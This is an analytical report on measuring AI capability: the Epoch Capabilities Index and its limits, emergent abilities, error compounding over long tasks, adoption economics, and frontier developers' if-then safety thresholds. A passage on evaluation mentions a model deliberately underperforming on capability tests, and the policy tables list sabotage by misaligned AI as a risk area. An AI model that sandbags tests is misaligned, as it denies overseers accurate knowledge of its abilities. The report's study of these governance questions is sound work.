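Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal rises mean only that the odds of success (the score divided by the failure rate) grow by the same factor. The odds are e^(α(C − D)), so with a slope α of 0.1, each 10-point rise multiplies them by about 2.7, wherever the model starts.

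The scores do not require this choice of scale. A researcher could instead define ability as e^(C/10) and adjust the formula to match. Four models spaced 10 points apart on the old scale would then have abilities in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4 : 20, and linear growth would become exponential. Both scales predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could show which one is right.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection by comparing the index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the intervals come from modelling assumptions. So a straight line on the index does not prove that AI improves by the same amount each year. The objection does not affect the index's ranking of the models, which is the same on either scale.

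### What GPT-6 Astra's overall score hides

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jaeho Lee also gives separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167.

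Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates a model's ability in one subject using only that subject's benchmarks, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index. Astra's mathematics score of 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, Astra's general score predicts a result of 52%. Its subject scores predict 62% if the benchmark tests mathematics and 48% if it tests software engineering. Fable 5.1 would get 55% on the software version, so a firm that used the general index to choose between the two for coding would pick Astra, the weaker coding model.

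Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out that the method measures how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. Astra's two subject scores therefore don't show that it is better at math than at programming by human standards. The method also makes all subject scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show which field has progressed faster.

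Companies' models also have lasting strengths and weaknesses. Most generations of Claude have done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores predict, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two dimensions account for most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general ability. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness", meaning strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

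Even within one kind of work, different models can lead on different qualities. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points above Sol on a test of long office assignments, but Sol presented its work better than any other model.

The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. This matters for safety because a model could become much better at attacking computers with little effect on its general score. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to calculate a separate cyber score.

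A single scale works even less well when it includes people as well as AI models. In early 2026 the best models scored much higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 than on ARC-AGI-3, so ARC-AGI-3 was the harder test for AI. For most people ARC-AGI-3 is clearly easier, since some members of the public won its games without training and very few could solve a research-level mathematics problem. A scale that gives each benchmark one difficulty therefore cannot fit both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an independent forum analysis, instead gives each person or model four abilities. This no longer produces a single ranking, and each ability has to be estimated from the same limited set of scores.

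### When developers choose which scores to report

Some of the index's data comes from developers' own reports, and a developer may leave out results that look bad. Suppose a model with an ability of 150 takes eight tests, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and scores 40, 43, 46, 49, 51, 54, 57 and 60%. The average of 50% gives the correct ability. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, the average is 55.5% and the estimated ability is 152.2. The 2.2-point error is about as large as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

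Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. This helps less with models that developers have trained to do well on particular benchmarks, because those models will still score highly on independent tests. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weights models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models.

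The selection of benchmarks can also distort the index. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions were often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make its questions count about twice as much, even if the models' answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind funded the study and two of the five authors worked there, but the code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with different benchmarks.

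### The trend and its uncertainty

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points, and the trend is about 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16.

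GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. They are 16 points apart, a rate of about 15 points a year, which is inside that interval. The comparison can't rule out a moderate change of pace, because it uses only two models and Epoch AI has changed its method since 2025.

GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but since February 2024 the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

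A single rate for the whole period may also hide an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration.

They also tested the method on simulated data. It usually found a real doubling within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a 50% probability of acceleration to only 72%.

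METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, which makes the acceleration more credible. But the two measures could share a bias. *General capability*, a copy of the essay on scales, notes that people create benchmarks partly in response to the models of the day, and raises this as a problem for interpreting the 2024 acceleration. For example, if designers wrote more puzzles with checkable answers just as models were learning to solve such puzzles, both measures might exaggerate the change. (On Anthropic's version of the index, a more recent acceleration is about 1.9-fold, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.)

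Forecasts become much less certain when researchers convert the index into task lengths. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the horizon grows exponentially with the index, which turns small errors in ability into large errors in time.

The conversion may not hold for real work either. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would give it a horizon of about 33 hours, roughly nine times GPT-5's 214 minutes. Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of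 METR's chart implied.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that topped the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

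## Why steady gains in capability can change effects sharply

The best models have gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, but the effects of AI need not grow as evenly. A firm may have no use for a model through several upgrades, then give it a whole category of work after one more. The firm has reached an impact threshold, around which effects change much faster than ability. A sudden rise in a benchmark score can look like evidence of one, even when the scoring rule alone produced the jump.

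### Sudden jumps in scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In the paper's charts, scores stay near chance as models grow, then climb steeply. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until their training took about 2 × 10²² calculations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

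Jumps like these are hard to forecast because smaller models' scores don't show them coming. When given only one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested.

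Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing metrics produce apparent emergence, while metrics that give credit gradually show smooth and predictable improvement. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others:

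| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct digits | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Chance that the whole number is right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If only fully correct numbers count, a model's score stays near zero until the model gets about 80% of the digits right and then climbs rapidly, even though its share of correct digits rises steadily from the start.

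Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility. For six of their tasks, they also calculated cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought the scoring metric could be only part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model picks one of several options.

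Some later results support the view that sharp jumps in capability aren't always produced by the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, with two gradual metrics: the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. Both began to improve once the model's training loss fell below a certain level, just as ordinary accuracy did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, and changing the metric would not remove that limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric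 explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in gradual metrics and inside models during training.

All-or-nothing metrics can still be the right ones, as with the expense claims in OSWorld 2.0. If the ten digits are an account number, the payment arrives only when all of them are right, so the jump in usefulness is real. The average number of correct digits is still worth recording because it shows that the jump is coming. Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing about whether people can predict the change, and did not object to all-or-nothing metrics as such.

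### Errors that add up over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to long jobs in which one mistake ruins the result. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to get the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
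|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When a model's success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing a 500-step job without an error rises from under 1% to about 61%. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement would look like progress levelling off.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%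 per step, that chance would have remained above 50% for 68 turns.

Accuracy fell partly because mistakes already in the conversation made new ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. In a version of the task with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

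Correcting errors raises an agent's success rate on long tasks. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in the number of errors made.

### The half-life model and its limits

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of a constant error rate to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so that

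P(success) = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the human time and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The model also predicts how quickly an agent's success rate on a particular job rises. When the half-life is a quarter of the job's length, the agent succeeds 6% of the time. After the half-life doubles three times, it succeeds 71% of the time. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, that takes 21 months, but Ord calculates that getting from 50% to 99% would take about four years. AI agents could therefore take over work that tolerates failures long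 before work that doesn't.

The constant-failure-rate model roughly fitted the early data, but success depended less on task length than the model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, puts the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Human results differed from the model even more. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, from which the model would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

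In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher's analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a more flexible formula,

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the scale. A value of 1 for k gives the half-life model, and a lower value means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

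The choice of formula matters a great deal for very reliable work. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, its 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes under the half-life model, about 2.5 minutes under METR's curve, which has a slope of 0.7, and about 12 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data fit the last two formulas about equally well.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't even establish that the failure rate falls. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, and an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task but never fails at an easy one. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56.25% of three-hour tasks. If we treat all the tasks as equally hard, the failure rate appears to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although it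 is constant within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model's runs. For five leading models in the older of METR's two datasets, the runs gave evidence against a falling rate, but this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

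### When AI plus checking costs less than a person

Adoption can turn sharply because a manager who assigns a job usually has to choose one option. Suppose an AI attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If it fails, a person does the job for H. The expected cost is c + v + (1 − q)H, which is lower than H when

q > (c + v)/H.

Suppose a repair costs $100 by hand, or $5 by AI plus $35 to check, and failed AI repairs are redone by hand. Using AI then saves money only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. The average cost is $105 at a 35% success rate and $95 at 45%, so a modest improvement can be enough to shift the work from people to AI. Failures that the check misses add to the cost, so the AI needs a higher success rate where mistakes are expensive.

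The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* combines this kind of reasoning with Ord's half-life model. If an agent retries until it succeeds, its cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows in proportion to length. If one attempt costs a fraction r of what a person would cost, the agent is cheaper on tasks shorter than

T × log₂(1/r).

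At a tenth of the human cost, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to 3.3 half-lives long. At a hundredth, the limit is 6.6 half-lives. A 90% price cut only doubles the limit, and doubling the half-life would do the same. The post concludes that reliability matters far more than price. The case is stronger when humans must check the work, because if checking takes 30% as long as doing the job, even a free agent is cheaper only up to 1.7 half-lives.

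The doubts about the half-life model also apply to this calculation. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails at a task will often fail again, so passing the job to a person may be cheaper than retrying.

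If the success rates at which firms switch to AI are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, adoption across the economy grows gradually even though each firm switches abruptly. Adoption jumps only when many firms have similar costs and standards, or when one improvement, such as cheaper checking, lowers the success rate that many firms need.

### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

Work that AI can't do holds back the whole. If AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor s and people do the rest at the old pace, one after the other, then

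overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole job can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that 90% instantly, the speed-up is only tenfold, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Automating 99% raises the cap to a hundredfold. Bottlenecks can therefore limit the effect of large gains in capability for years, and automating the last few steps can then add more speed than automating all the earlier ones did.

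Software offers the best evidence so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity, measured in saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the gain was only about 50% for new projects and 30% for releases, according to MIT Sloan. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

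Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If we use economists' usual formula and, for illustration, weight the two inputs equally, multiplying the AI input by 2.8 raises output by 24%, while increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. If this is roughly right, better coding tools alone will add little more, and most of the remaining gain depends on the human steps.

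*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend. The study's main estimate of the effect of AI, which compared developers with colleagues in the same month, was 1.46-fold. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

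Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use, and the company approached its target only in the tenth month. The median submission size grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra submissions were not just smaller pieces of the same work. Developers using AI produced about 44% more in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

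Code review, in which a colleague checks a change before the company accepts it, absorbed much of the strain. Total submissions grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Part of the company's answer was to do less human review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
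| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

In the software example at the start of this report, maintainers stop reading repairs once the repairs become dependable enough, whereas people at this company read less because there was more to read. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. They also do not measure the value of the extra code.

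AI review does not seem to have solved the problem of volume elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, finds no support for the idea that it does. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

### Progress that speeds up further progress

Feedback occurs when a gain in ability makes the next gain come sooner. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in some measure of ability. What happens next depends on whether each later doubling takes less or more time than the one before.

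| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 21.6 months | 4.5 years |
| The same | 24 months | 10 years |
| 20% longer | 26.4 months | 26 years |

In the first row, the formula fits an unlimited number of doublings into five years. That is impossible in practice, so some other limit, such as energy, money or the time experiments take, must slow progress first. Which row applies depends on the balance between two forces. Help from AI shortens the doublings, while research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, which lengthens them. A small shift in that balance can turn a process that fades into a runaway one, or the reverse. During the first two years, however, the three paths differ by less than five months, which is easy to mistake for noise.

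Bottlenecks also limit feedback. If people still have to do a tenth of the research at their old pace, AI can't speed up the whole more than tenfold, however good it becomes. Whether AI companies are already in such a feedback loop is disputed. METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI-assisted research, while two economists cited in *The Real World vs the Graphs* attribute much of it to spending and other inputs.

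### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had improved abruptly. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record speed had been rising by one knot every ten years and then jumped by 35 knots, the jump would count as 350 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. Ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five were each worth ten to a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) lists 53 smaller or less certain cases in all.

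One of the trends is the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts (2015) puts the first non-stop flight, by a converted bomber in 1919, at 351 years of progress, and the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, at about 500. Improvements within one kind of transport were much smaller. The Lockheed Constellation airliner of 1945 represented 25 years of progress, and the steamship *Oregon* of 1884 represented ten.

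The study is good evidence that large jumps can happen, but it doesn't establish how often, because the group searched for jumps instead of choosing trends at random. It also measured performance rather than effects, and either can jump without the other. The 1919 flight broke the speed record by a wide margin, but ordinary passengers kept crossing the Atlantic by ship for decades. Steady improvement can also change use suddenly when it crosses a cost threshold. The history therefore makes jumps in AI ability more plausible, but it is only indirect evidence about jumps in effects.

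### When a threshold is worth tracking

People can draw a line at any level of ability, but tracking it is worthwhile only under three conditions.

One reason to single out a range of capability is that effects rise steeply there. Suppose a firm's repairs take 50 steps, each of which must succeed. As an agent's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the share of repairs it completes rises from 8% to 61%, so that range deserves close attention. If effects instead rise gently throughout, as they have so far across releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues, no range stands out, and the firm would do better to follow the trend.

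The second condition is that someone can detect the threshold early enough. Suppose the firm needs nine months to install monitoring, wants it ready when agents reach 99% success per step, and expects the error rate to halve every six months. It has to start when agents reach about 97.2% per step and complete only 24% of the repairs. If it waits until they complete half, it has less than three months left. Measuring individual steps as well as finished repairs gives the firm more warning, if errors do accumulate this way. Where an ability appears suddenly on every metric, or depends on feedback that looks like noise at first, there may be no useful warning.

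The third condition is that an action depends on the threshold. The repair firm has no reason to act differently when a model passes 170 on the Epoch index, so that score is not a useful threshold for it. The firm does need to watch for 97.2% per step, because that is when it must order the monitoring. Waiting for the threshold makes sense only if acting early is expensive. If the monitoring is cheap, the firm can install it now.

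## How a capability threshold becomes a rule for action

AI developers have to decide in advance what they will do about a dangerous capability and when, because safeguards take months to build and the capability may arrive before they are ready. Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes the policies side by side.

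### The parts of an if-then rule

Anthropic (2026) calls such rules if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. A test result usually connects the two halves. The "High" level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has these parts:

- The described ability is giving a novice (someone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
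- The trigger result is a score on automated tests. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have the ability.
- The safeguards are security controls against theft of the model, and protections against misuse that must be in place before outsiders can use it.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as a laboratory study. If the scores stay below the indicative level, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

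OpenAI compares what a novice can do with a model's help to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools instead, the baseline would include other companies' chatbots, and each new model might add only a little help while the total danger kept rising.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. Outsiders can therefore read the description of the ability and the safeguards, but not the test score that is supposed to connect them.

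### What a threshold can measure

A threshold can describe something other than an ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares four kinds of threshold in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

| Threshold on | Example | Case for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training used more than a set number of calculations | Easy to measure, and more computing power has usually meant more ability | Misses small but dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
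| Capability | The model can give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen | Closer to the danger than computing power, and easier to measure than risk | Ignores how people will use the model |
| Outcome | The model makes possible a specific scenario that ends in catastrophe | Tests the model against a particular harm, so harmless uses of the same ability matter less | Depends on choosing the right scenarios |
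| Estimated risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a certain harm by more than a set amount | Limits the harm itself | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |

(The Forum gives no drawback for outcome thresholds, so that entry is an inference from how they work.)

Regulators use risk thresholds in aviation, where they can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. No such records exist for AI. Suppose a model raises the chance that a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds from 1% to 3%. If 20 groups a year try the attack, the model adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. But if the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 100, the model could add between 0.1 and 2, and regulators couldn't tell whether it exceeded a limit of one a year. A capability threshold doesn't require an estimate of the number of groups,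 only of how much the model helps them.

This is why Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The Frontier Model Forum also considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, and sees computing power as at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely.

Real policies mix types of threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds capability levels, but its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and its level for cyberattacks both depend on expected harm. The company therefore has to estimate harm as well as test the model.

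### Three developers' policies

The Google DeepMind column below describes version 3.0 of the company's policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes. The Anthropic column describes *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation), machine learning research, misalignment |
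| Levels | One description for each threshold | High and Critical in each area | "Critical Capability Levels", the least a model must be able to do to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route |
| What follows | Safeguards the company plans to adopt, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security and deployment measures, with conditions for halting |
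| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not compared here |

The policies differ most in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

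Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The current version makes delay depend much more on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It may stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if its safeguards are weaker than those of its relevant competitors and those competitors can all make a strong case that their models are safe.

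Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Anthropic answers that outside bodies should ultimately judge the safety of every leading developer's models. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives one person's view of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the earlier version was less binding than many readers assumed.

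### The European and Californian rules

Two sets of rules now give these policies some legal force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a new one, and cannot leave the later levels blank, as Anthropic largely did in 2023.

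California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Both rules let the developer decide how dangerous a model must be before it crosses a threshold. This gives companies a reason to make modest, vague promises, which are hard to break. Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes its aim as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further, so failing to follow one of those might not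 break the law.

### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

Easy tests are good for ruling out an ability, but passing one is weak evidence that a model has it. A model that can't repair a login page can't keep a large program in working order, but one that can repair the page might still fail at everything else the larger job requires.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results are still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such studies finish.

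A failed test rules out an ability only if the testers did enough to elicit it, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, its framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious estimate of how well the model could have done.

As models improve, developers tend to reach a point where they can no longer easily show that a model is safe but don't yet have good evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the stricter safeguards there as a precaution. OpenAI did something similar with its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security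 requirements. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

Acting early protects against the developer's own model, but it does less to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened the case.

### When a negative result isn't enough

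Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test detects 80% of models that have crossed and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 90 test positive. The chance that a model has crossed is therefore

80/(80 + 90) ≈ 47% after a positive result, and 20/(20 + 810) ≈ 2.4% after a negative one.

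Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. A needless safeguard might block legitimate research or delay a useful product. If a missed crossing costs 50 times as much, and p is the chance that the model has crossed, adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51 ≈ 2%.

The developer should therefore keep the safeguards even after a negative result. It should also have added them before the test, since 10% is well above 2%. A test like this can't change the decision.

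The developer could use the test as an early warning by lowering the score that counts as positive, so that it catches 95% of crossings but gives false alarms for 30% of the other models. A positive result would then mean only a 26% chance that the model has crossed, but a negative result would mean a 0.8% chance, which is low enough to relax the safeguards. The table shows the losses for the same 1,000 models, counting each needless safeguard as 1.

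| Rule | Missed crossings | Needless safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Add them after a positive result on the original test | 20 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Always add them | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Add them after a positive result at the lower score | 5 | 270 | 520 |

These figures are invented, and small changes to them can change the decision. If a missed crossing were only 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard, the cut-off would be 4.8%, and a negative result on the original test would be enough. Running two tests would help less than it seems, because weak elicitation could make a model fail both.

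Developers also need margins because models keep improving while safeguards are being built. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Its current policy gives an illustration in which effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer measured in effective computing power would last about ten months, or about five if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. OpenAI doesn't set a fixed margin either, but it starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

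### An assessment of twelve policies

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passages that support it and a suggestion for improvement.

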